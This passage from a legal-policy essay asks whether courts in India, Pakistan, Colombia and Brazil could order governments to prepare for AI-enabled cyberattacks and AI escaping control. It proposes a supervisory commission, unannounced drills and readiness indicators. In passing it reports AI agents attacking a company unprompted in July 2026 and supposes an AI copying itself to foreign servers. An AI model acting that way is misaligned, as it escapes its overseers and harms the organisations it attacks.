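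The government would also attack the companies' reports because they come from foreign firms that gain attention by describing their products as powerful, and because none of those firms would be in court to answer questions. That is a fair criticism of a chief executive's remark in an interview, but it is much less persuasive against failures that a company admitted to a state prosecutor, since no business wants that kind of attention.

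India and Brazil would find it awkward to dismiss the international report, because both had members on the panel that advised its writers. India's member, Ravindran, later chaired the committee on the guidelines. Pakistan and Colombia had no members on the panel, but a petitioner in Pakistan could cite *Shehla Zia* as precedent for relying on foreign research.

The government would most often quote the report's finding that AI could not yet cause a loss of control. The petitioner would answer with what happened afterwards, above all the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The domestic attacks would probably help her case more than any of this. Criminals carried them out with ordinary tools, so they don't prove that AI is dangerous, but they do prove that hospitals, banks and courts in these countries fail under attack. She would then have to show only that AI makes attacks easier. She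 has no comparable local evidence for an AI system out of control, so that half of her petition would rest almost entirely on foreign documents.

### Developers abroad

Government lawyers would say that the petitioner has sued the wrong people, since no ministry in Islamabad or Bogotá trains a frontier model. She could follow Shah's approach in *Leghari* and ask for adaptation. For example, grid operators can practise running the system by hand, banks can prepare to settle payments offline, and laboratories can learn to spot an unfamiliar disease. These measures help wherever the model was trained, and also against storms and ordinary hackers.

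The answer works for attacks but much less well for an AI system that has escaped control. If an AI copied itself to servers in several countries, Pakistan could disconnect its own critical networks and call other governments, but little else. A plan for those steps is worth having, but a judge might reasonably question whether it deserves a court order.

Courts do have some power over foreign developers. The news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in Delhi for training ChatGPT on its articles. By May 2026 the judges had heard the arguments and reserved their decision, according to a Mumbai law firm writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge suspended the social network X nationwide for defying his orders. The company complied, paid its fines and was back online by October.

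Both examples concern what a company offers to local users. A country can set conditions for companies that sell there, as the European Union does with its AI Act, which Chambers notes applies to Indian companies selling in the EU. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, might be able to do the same. Pakistan would be more likely to lose the service. Neither country could block a model that anyone can download and run.

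A petitioner might also want the court to order the government to push for an international treaty. Judges almost never give orders about diplomacy, and the timing is bad, since Senado Notícias reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had set AI regulation aside when they met in late September.

### Where the petition would probably fail

India's Supreme Court would hear the petition but very likely close the case within a hearing or two. The obstacle would be the argument that defeated Goswami, that AI is technical and a matter of policy, and the new institutions would make that argument easier for the judges to adopt. They would probably tell the petitioner to send her suggestions to the government. She would have a better chance in a High Court, with a petition that relied on the Disaster Management Act and did not raise other questions of AI policy.

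A High Court in Pakistan might well send notices to the ministries and require them to explain what has happened to the AI Directorate. I expect the petitioner would lose if she asked for more than the AI policy commits the government to do. Under the 2024 amendment, she would have to request every order she wanted in her initial petition, and the Federal Constitutional Court could still reverse the High Court's order on appeal.

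Colombia offers the best prospect of a partial win. A tutela would probably fail because the petitioner could not show that she in particular was threatened. A popular action would probably proceed and could end in an order to finish the overdue work on digital security, but that order might come years later and not address loss of control.

In Brazil, a citizen acting alone could not get her case into the Supreme Court. If a political party brought it for her, the judges would probably ask the president and Congress for information and wait to see what the Chamber of Deputies did with the AI bill. The judges are willing to order the government to write plans, and in March 2024 they gave it 90 days to write one against fires in the Pantanal wetlands and the Amazon. But satellites had already recorded those fires, while a petition on catastrophic AI risk would concern harm that has not yet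 happened.

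## Would continuing supervision suit AI risk?

If a judge in Lahore or Bogotá agrees that her government must prepare for AI-enabled attacks and for an AI system that escapes its developers' control, she has to write an order that officials can follow and that she can check. The climate commission in *Leghari* is the obvious model, though a decade later the faults in its design are easy to see.

### A commission on AI emergencies

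The rules of Shah's commission allowed the chairman and any four officials to approve a report on the officials' own work. Departments had to help when the commission wrote to them, but the Lahore High Court set no deadline for their replies.

An AI commission could have about fifteen members. Eight would be officials from bodies that would have to act in an emergency: the disaster agency, the cyber response team, the health and IT ministries, the grid operator, the central bank and two provincial governments. The other seven would hold no government post. They might include an epidemiologist, a power engineer, a doctor who has run a large hospital, a computer security specialist, an AI researcher and a civil liberties lawyer, with a retired judge as chair.

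The officials would write the plan, since Hassan was probably right that people are less likely to ignore a plan they helped write. But only the seven outsiders would sign the findings on whether it worked, and four of them would have to attend every meeting. The commission's office would be at a university or in the court's registry, whereas in *Leghari* it was in the ministry being supervised. The petitioner's lawyer should stay off the commission, because Leghari's lawyer joined the one in his case and nobody in the courtroom then had a reason to dispute its figures.

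Like Shah's commission, this one could question officials, inspect sites and bring in experts. It could demand existing plans, contracts, budgets and the results of drills, and any department that did not answer within 14 days would have to explain itself at the next hearing. The timetable might look like this:

| Time after the order | What the commission files with the judge |
|---|---|
| 30 days | A list of existing plans, what they leave out, and a named official responsible for each gap |
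| 6 months | A complete plan with its cost |
| 9 months | The results of the first unannounced drill |
| Every 3 months | Serious incidents, drills, and money released compared with money promised |
| 14 days after a major incident anywhere in the world | A short note on whether the plan still holds |
| 24 months | A final report, after which the case closes unless the petitioner can name an unfinished task |

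The cost estimate comes from Colombia's ruling on displaced families. In the last row, the petitioner has a power that Shah gave only to a committee on which officials held half the seats.

In Colombia, Law 472, which governs popular actions, already lets the judge appoint a committee to verify compliance. Its members include the parties, the responsible agency, the state watchdog and a non-governmental organisation. In Pakistan, the petition would have to specifically request a commission, and officials might resist it. In 2015 the Islamabad High Court set up a commission to review the laws on the capital's environment, and senior officials complained that its powers encroached on an autonomous agency, according to The Express Tribune's *Saving Islamabad's environment*.

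### What she could supervise

Emergency plans are the easiest part for a court to supervise, because a judge can read them and ask who has practised them. India's government released its overdue disaster plan soon after the Supreme Court asked for it.

She could also order the cyber agency to keep a register of serious AI incidents, though companies may not want to report them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants pointed to aviation, in which companies had hesitated to share data directly with the regulator. The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report their mistakes in confidence. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish airlines. A bank in Karachi might similarly tell a university about an attack it would hide from the central bank.

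A third task is an inventory of the government's own AI, which Pakistan's AI policy already promises. For this petition the judge would need a much shorter list than the one Goswami wanted in India, covering only software that can act on power, water, payments or medical supplies without a person approving each step. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns American agencies, suggests that if AI causes systematic problems, courts could order outside audits or changes to how agencies buy it. It also suggests disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and would answer a supplier's objection that the list reveals trade secrets.

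A supervising judge could check whether money promised to a safety institute had arrived, much as Brazil's Supreme Court protected the Climate Fund, but the size of the institute's budget is a question for parliament.

### What she could not

An order from a court in Lahore would not reach a training run in California. Even a domestic developer could argue that stopping its training run would achieve nothing, because a foreign company would build the same model. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Urgenda* (2019), holding that the state had to cut emissions whatever other countries did. But in 2024 a Dutch appeals court refused to order Shell to make a specific cut, partly because other traders would sell the fuel Shell gave up. An essay on Verfassungsblog calls the two positions apparently contradictory, but accepts that a company's trade moves more easily than a country's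 industries. AI training is probably closer to Shell's trade, since a developer can rent computers almost anywhere.

Military and intelligence systems would be almost as hard to supervise. A protective order depends on officials admitting that a document exists, and India's government did not cooperate even with the experts the Supreme Court appointed to investigate the Pegasus spyware.

A judge would also struggle to find out how a model behaves. In *Commitments Without Architecture*, Shekhar and Shyam (2026) argue that the audit mechanism in India's draft rules for AI in its courts cannot inspect the systems it is supposed to oversee. If the country's top judges have not secured the means to inspect software in their own courtrooms, a High Court is unlikely to be able to examine a frontier model. At most, it could order ministries to test the models they buy and file the results.

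### Keeping up with the developers

The 28 hearing dates that Shah listed in his judgment were 32 days apart on average. By 2026 the leading developers were releasing new models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, so hearings at his pace would roughly match the releases. But one gap between hearings lasted 104 days, from 24 May to 5 September 2016, and Punjab's June deadline for the priority actions passed during it.

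Other courts were much slower. India's Supreme Court took 28 months to decide the government's request to loosen the order on power lines and bustards. The Bogotá tribunal was still checking on the Amazon orders after six years. If a case as long as *Leghari* ended in December 2026, it would have begun in July 2024, two years before the attack by OpenAI's agents.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that AI development moves faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and has more immediate competitive consequences. These differences are a serious problem for any court that tries to regulate the models themselves. They matter less for a preparedness plan, because a hospital that can work without computers for a day is better protected whichever model an attacker uses.

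However, some events would make the plan out of date, and a fixed timetable would catch them late. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants wanted institutions that collect incident reports, usage data and other signals and use them to trigger reviews. The 14-day note is included for this reason. After the July 2026 attack, it would have required the commission to say within two weeks whether the plan covered agents that attack a company without anyone telling them to, instead of leaving the question for its next quarterly report.

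Researchers often propose an international scientific panel to settle such questions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, a blueprint for AI. The IPCC publishes slowly, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six full assessments in 37 years. The workshop participants also thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that AI developers would put the same pressure on a similar body. The International AI Safety Report is faster, with about a year between its first two editions, but a commission would still need to act between editions.

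### Who could advise her

Most of the plan needs little knowledge of AI. Grid engineers know how to run a substation by hand, and epidemiologists know how long a laboratory takes to identify a virus. The commission would need AI specialists mainly to say which attacks had become easier and what an escaped system might do.

India has plenty of these specialists. Carnegie India (2024) interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars for a single paper on AI regulation. People with no stake in the answer are harder to find. The government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the programme through which the IT ministry also pays for computing power and Indian language models. The nuclear regulator at Kudankulam had a similar tie to the operator it inspected. Academics may also have ties to industry. In 2022 Google promised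 a million dollars for a centre on responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee on India's AI guidelines, is a professor there. That is no reason to doubt his advice, but a court should publish who pays for its experts' work.

Pakistan's most obvious source of advisers is the National Center of Artificial Intelligence, a government-funded network of university laboratories. In Colombia, the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá has an AI research centre, and local lawyers have litigated over government software. Either country could also consult foreign researchers by video, as long as someone local knew the power grid.

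Judges need some training too. A 2024 UNESCO survey, cited by the Alternative Law Forum, an Indian lawyers' collective, found that 44 per cent of responding judges used tools like ChatGPT for work but only 9 per cent had received any training or information on AI. India's Supreme Court is better placed than most. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reports that Justice P. S. Narasimha heads the committee that drafted the court's AI rules. He also led the bench that settled the bustard dispute in 2025 by relying on a technical committee.

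The wording of the judge's question may matter as much as the choice of experts. To avoid the gap in the experts' report in *Shehla Zia*, the order should list the petitioner's specific fears and require the experts to answer each one.

### Measuring readiness

A climate judge can compare a government's plans with an outside standard, such as a temperature limit or a carbon budget, but AI has no equivalent. LSE (2026) has published a guide to scientific evidence in climate cases, which includes how to assess whether national action conforms with global targets. Even with such targets, judges in 2025 were cautious about turning broad rights into enforceable climate duties, according to Columbia Law School's review of the year.

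Without a standard, a commission tends to measure activity rather than results. The 66.11 per cent figure in *Leghari* measured reported progress, and the commission said that fully cataloguing the actions it had influenced was beyond its remit. An AI commission would need results that an outsider could observe or reproduce.

| Subject | Shows activity | Would show readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The operator has written a manual | Engineers run part of the grid by hand in an unannounced drill |
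| Hospitals | Staff attended a workshop | The share of hospitals that worked a full day without computers, and the treatments they postponed |
| Banks | The central bank filed a plan | The time needed to settle one day's payments offline |
| Disease | A laboratory bought equipment | The number of days it takes to identify an unfamiliar sample sent without warning |
| Incidents | The number of reports | The share of the incidents auditors discover that were already in the register |

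The last row addresses a common mistake in reading incident totals. If the number of reported incidents doubles, attackers may have become more successful or companies may have become more honest, and a judge cannot tell which from the total alone.

The commission could use these indicators to tell whether an attack would do less damage, which is most of what adaptation can offer, but not whether an attack had become less likely. They are even less informative about an AI system out of control. The commission could measure how long the authorities take to disconnect a critical network and reach their counterparts abroad, but nobody knows how much a fast response would help against a system that had already copied itself to other countries.

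In *Climate Change on Trial*, César Rodríguez-Garavito again includes symbolic and indirect effects, so he would count it as a gain if a minister started to treat AI attacks as a matter of citizens' rights. This is a reasonable way to judge a campaign, but a court that supervises emergency plans should put more weight on the drills.

### Surveillance and censorship

A court order to prevent the misuse of AI could help a government justify reading people's messages or blocking foreign services, much as the Amazon ruling helped Colombia's government justify Operation Artemisa. No AI ruling seems to have been used this way so far, but Pakistan has already restricted online services and speech on other grounds. It blocked the social network X from February 2024 to May 2025, citing national security, and in January 2025 it introduced prison terms of up to three years for spreading false information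 online.

India's experience is a milder warning. Aarati Sah asked for limits on what companies may build, while the government was already regulating what people may post, as LatestLaws' *Supreme Court Declines AI Regulation Mandate as Centre Moves with Draft Rules* shows. The court did not order those rules, so the example shows only what ministries tend to regulate first. Some of the rules may well be useful against fraud.

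Sander (2025) warns in *Confronting risks at the intersection of climate change and artificial intelligence* that AI has become part of the repressive surveillance of climate activists. A ministry told to detect dangerous uses of AI might buy the same tools and use them against the petitioners.

The judge can reduce the danger by drafting the order carefully. She could state that it creates no power to intercept messages, block websites or demand users' identities, and that any official who thinks the plan needs such a power must ask parliament. People affected by the plan could apply to her directly, which Delhi's slum dwellers could not do in time. She should also keep some details out of the public file, since a list of substations that engineers cannot run by hand would help an attacker.

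### What scholars take from climate cases

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest argument for copying climate litigation. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They think human rights law has equal potential for AI claims because climate claimants have already used it and, unlike most international law, it has courts where such claims can be tested.

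The main difficulty for Druzin and colleagues is that the usual test for when a state must protect someone requires a "real and immediate" risk to life. They reply that human rights bodies have relaxed this test for dangers to society at large. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN's Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Druzin and colleagues derive a broad duty for states to keep assessing the danger and to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the activity, including when it is carried out by private firms, which human rights law does not bind directly.

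These precedents are weaker than they may seem. In the rubbish tip case, the European Court ruled after a gas explosion had killed 39 people, and an expert report had warned the authorities about the gas beforehand. In *Daniel Billy*, the committee found that Australia had violated some of the islanders' rights but not their right to life, largely because the country still had time to protect them and had begun to do so. The committee's express support for precaution also concerns environmental damage.

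Even so, the reasoning in *Daniel Billy* suits a petition about preparedness rather well. It suggests that a state facing a danger some years away can satisfy the right to life by adapting in time, so a government that was not adapting would have a weaker defence. The broader duty to license AI developers would fall mainly on the United States and China, and neither accepts the jurisdiction of a human rights court that could enforce it.

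Verfassungsblog (2025), in an essay on the European Court of Human Rights, predicts that AI cases will emerge only after countries have applied their own AI rules. In 2025 Christiaan van Veen, a lawyer in the Dutch case against Shell, lectured on whether human rights litigation could "save the world" from environmental and digital disaster. Maastricht University's announcement, *Theo van Boven Lecture 2025* (2025), asks what risks people run by taking existential questions to court. One risk is that a judge dismisses the claim and ministers treat the dismissal as proof that they have done enough.

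### Patience or paperwork

The case for continuing supervision is that little about AI is settled. Parliament would have to guess now which rules will make sense in three years, whereas a judge who keeps a case open can correct her order as she learns more. She can also keep ministers' attention on a subject they would rather avoid. In *Leghari*, departments had done little in response to the climate ministry's reminders, but within two weeks of the first hearing they named officials to work on the Framework. Ministries are likely to postpone emergency planning for AI too, because it wins few votes and several of them would share the blame for neglecting it.

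One objection to continuing supervision is that officials learn to satisfy the court instead of preparing for the emergency. The Lahore High Court's list of sixteen focal persons included the same disaster official twice, and International IDEA found little trace of the committee that took over in 2018. A government could also cite a busy commission as its reason for not passing an AI law. The few people who know how to protect a network would often have to spend time writing quarterly reports.

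Both sides can find support in the record, but in the successful cases the people affected could see whether the order was being carried out. Villagers in India, for example, knew whether school lunches had arrived. Nobody depends on an AI emergency plan from day to day, so nobody would complain to the judge if it stopped working. The drills would have to reveal such failures instead, and reporters, hospital unions and the petitioner's own engineers would have to be free to watch them unless there was a specific security reason to exclude them.

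Supervision also suits a slow danger better than a sudden one. The cyberattacks already reported suggest that AI might make ordinary attacks steadily worse over several years, and a two-year case could then leave hospitals and banks noticeably better prepared. The commission would still be drafting its first plan if developers lost control of a far more capable system next spring.
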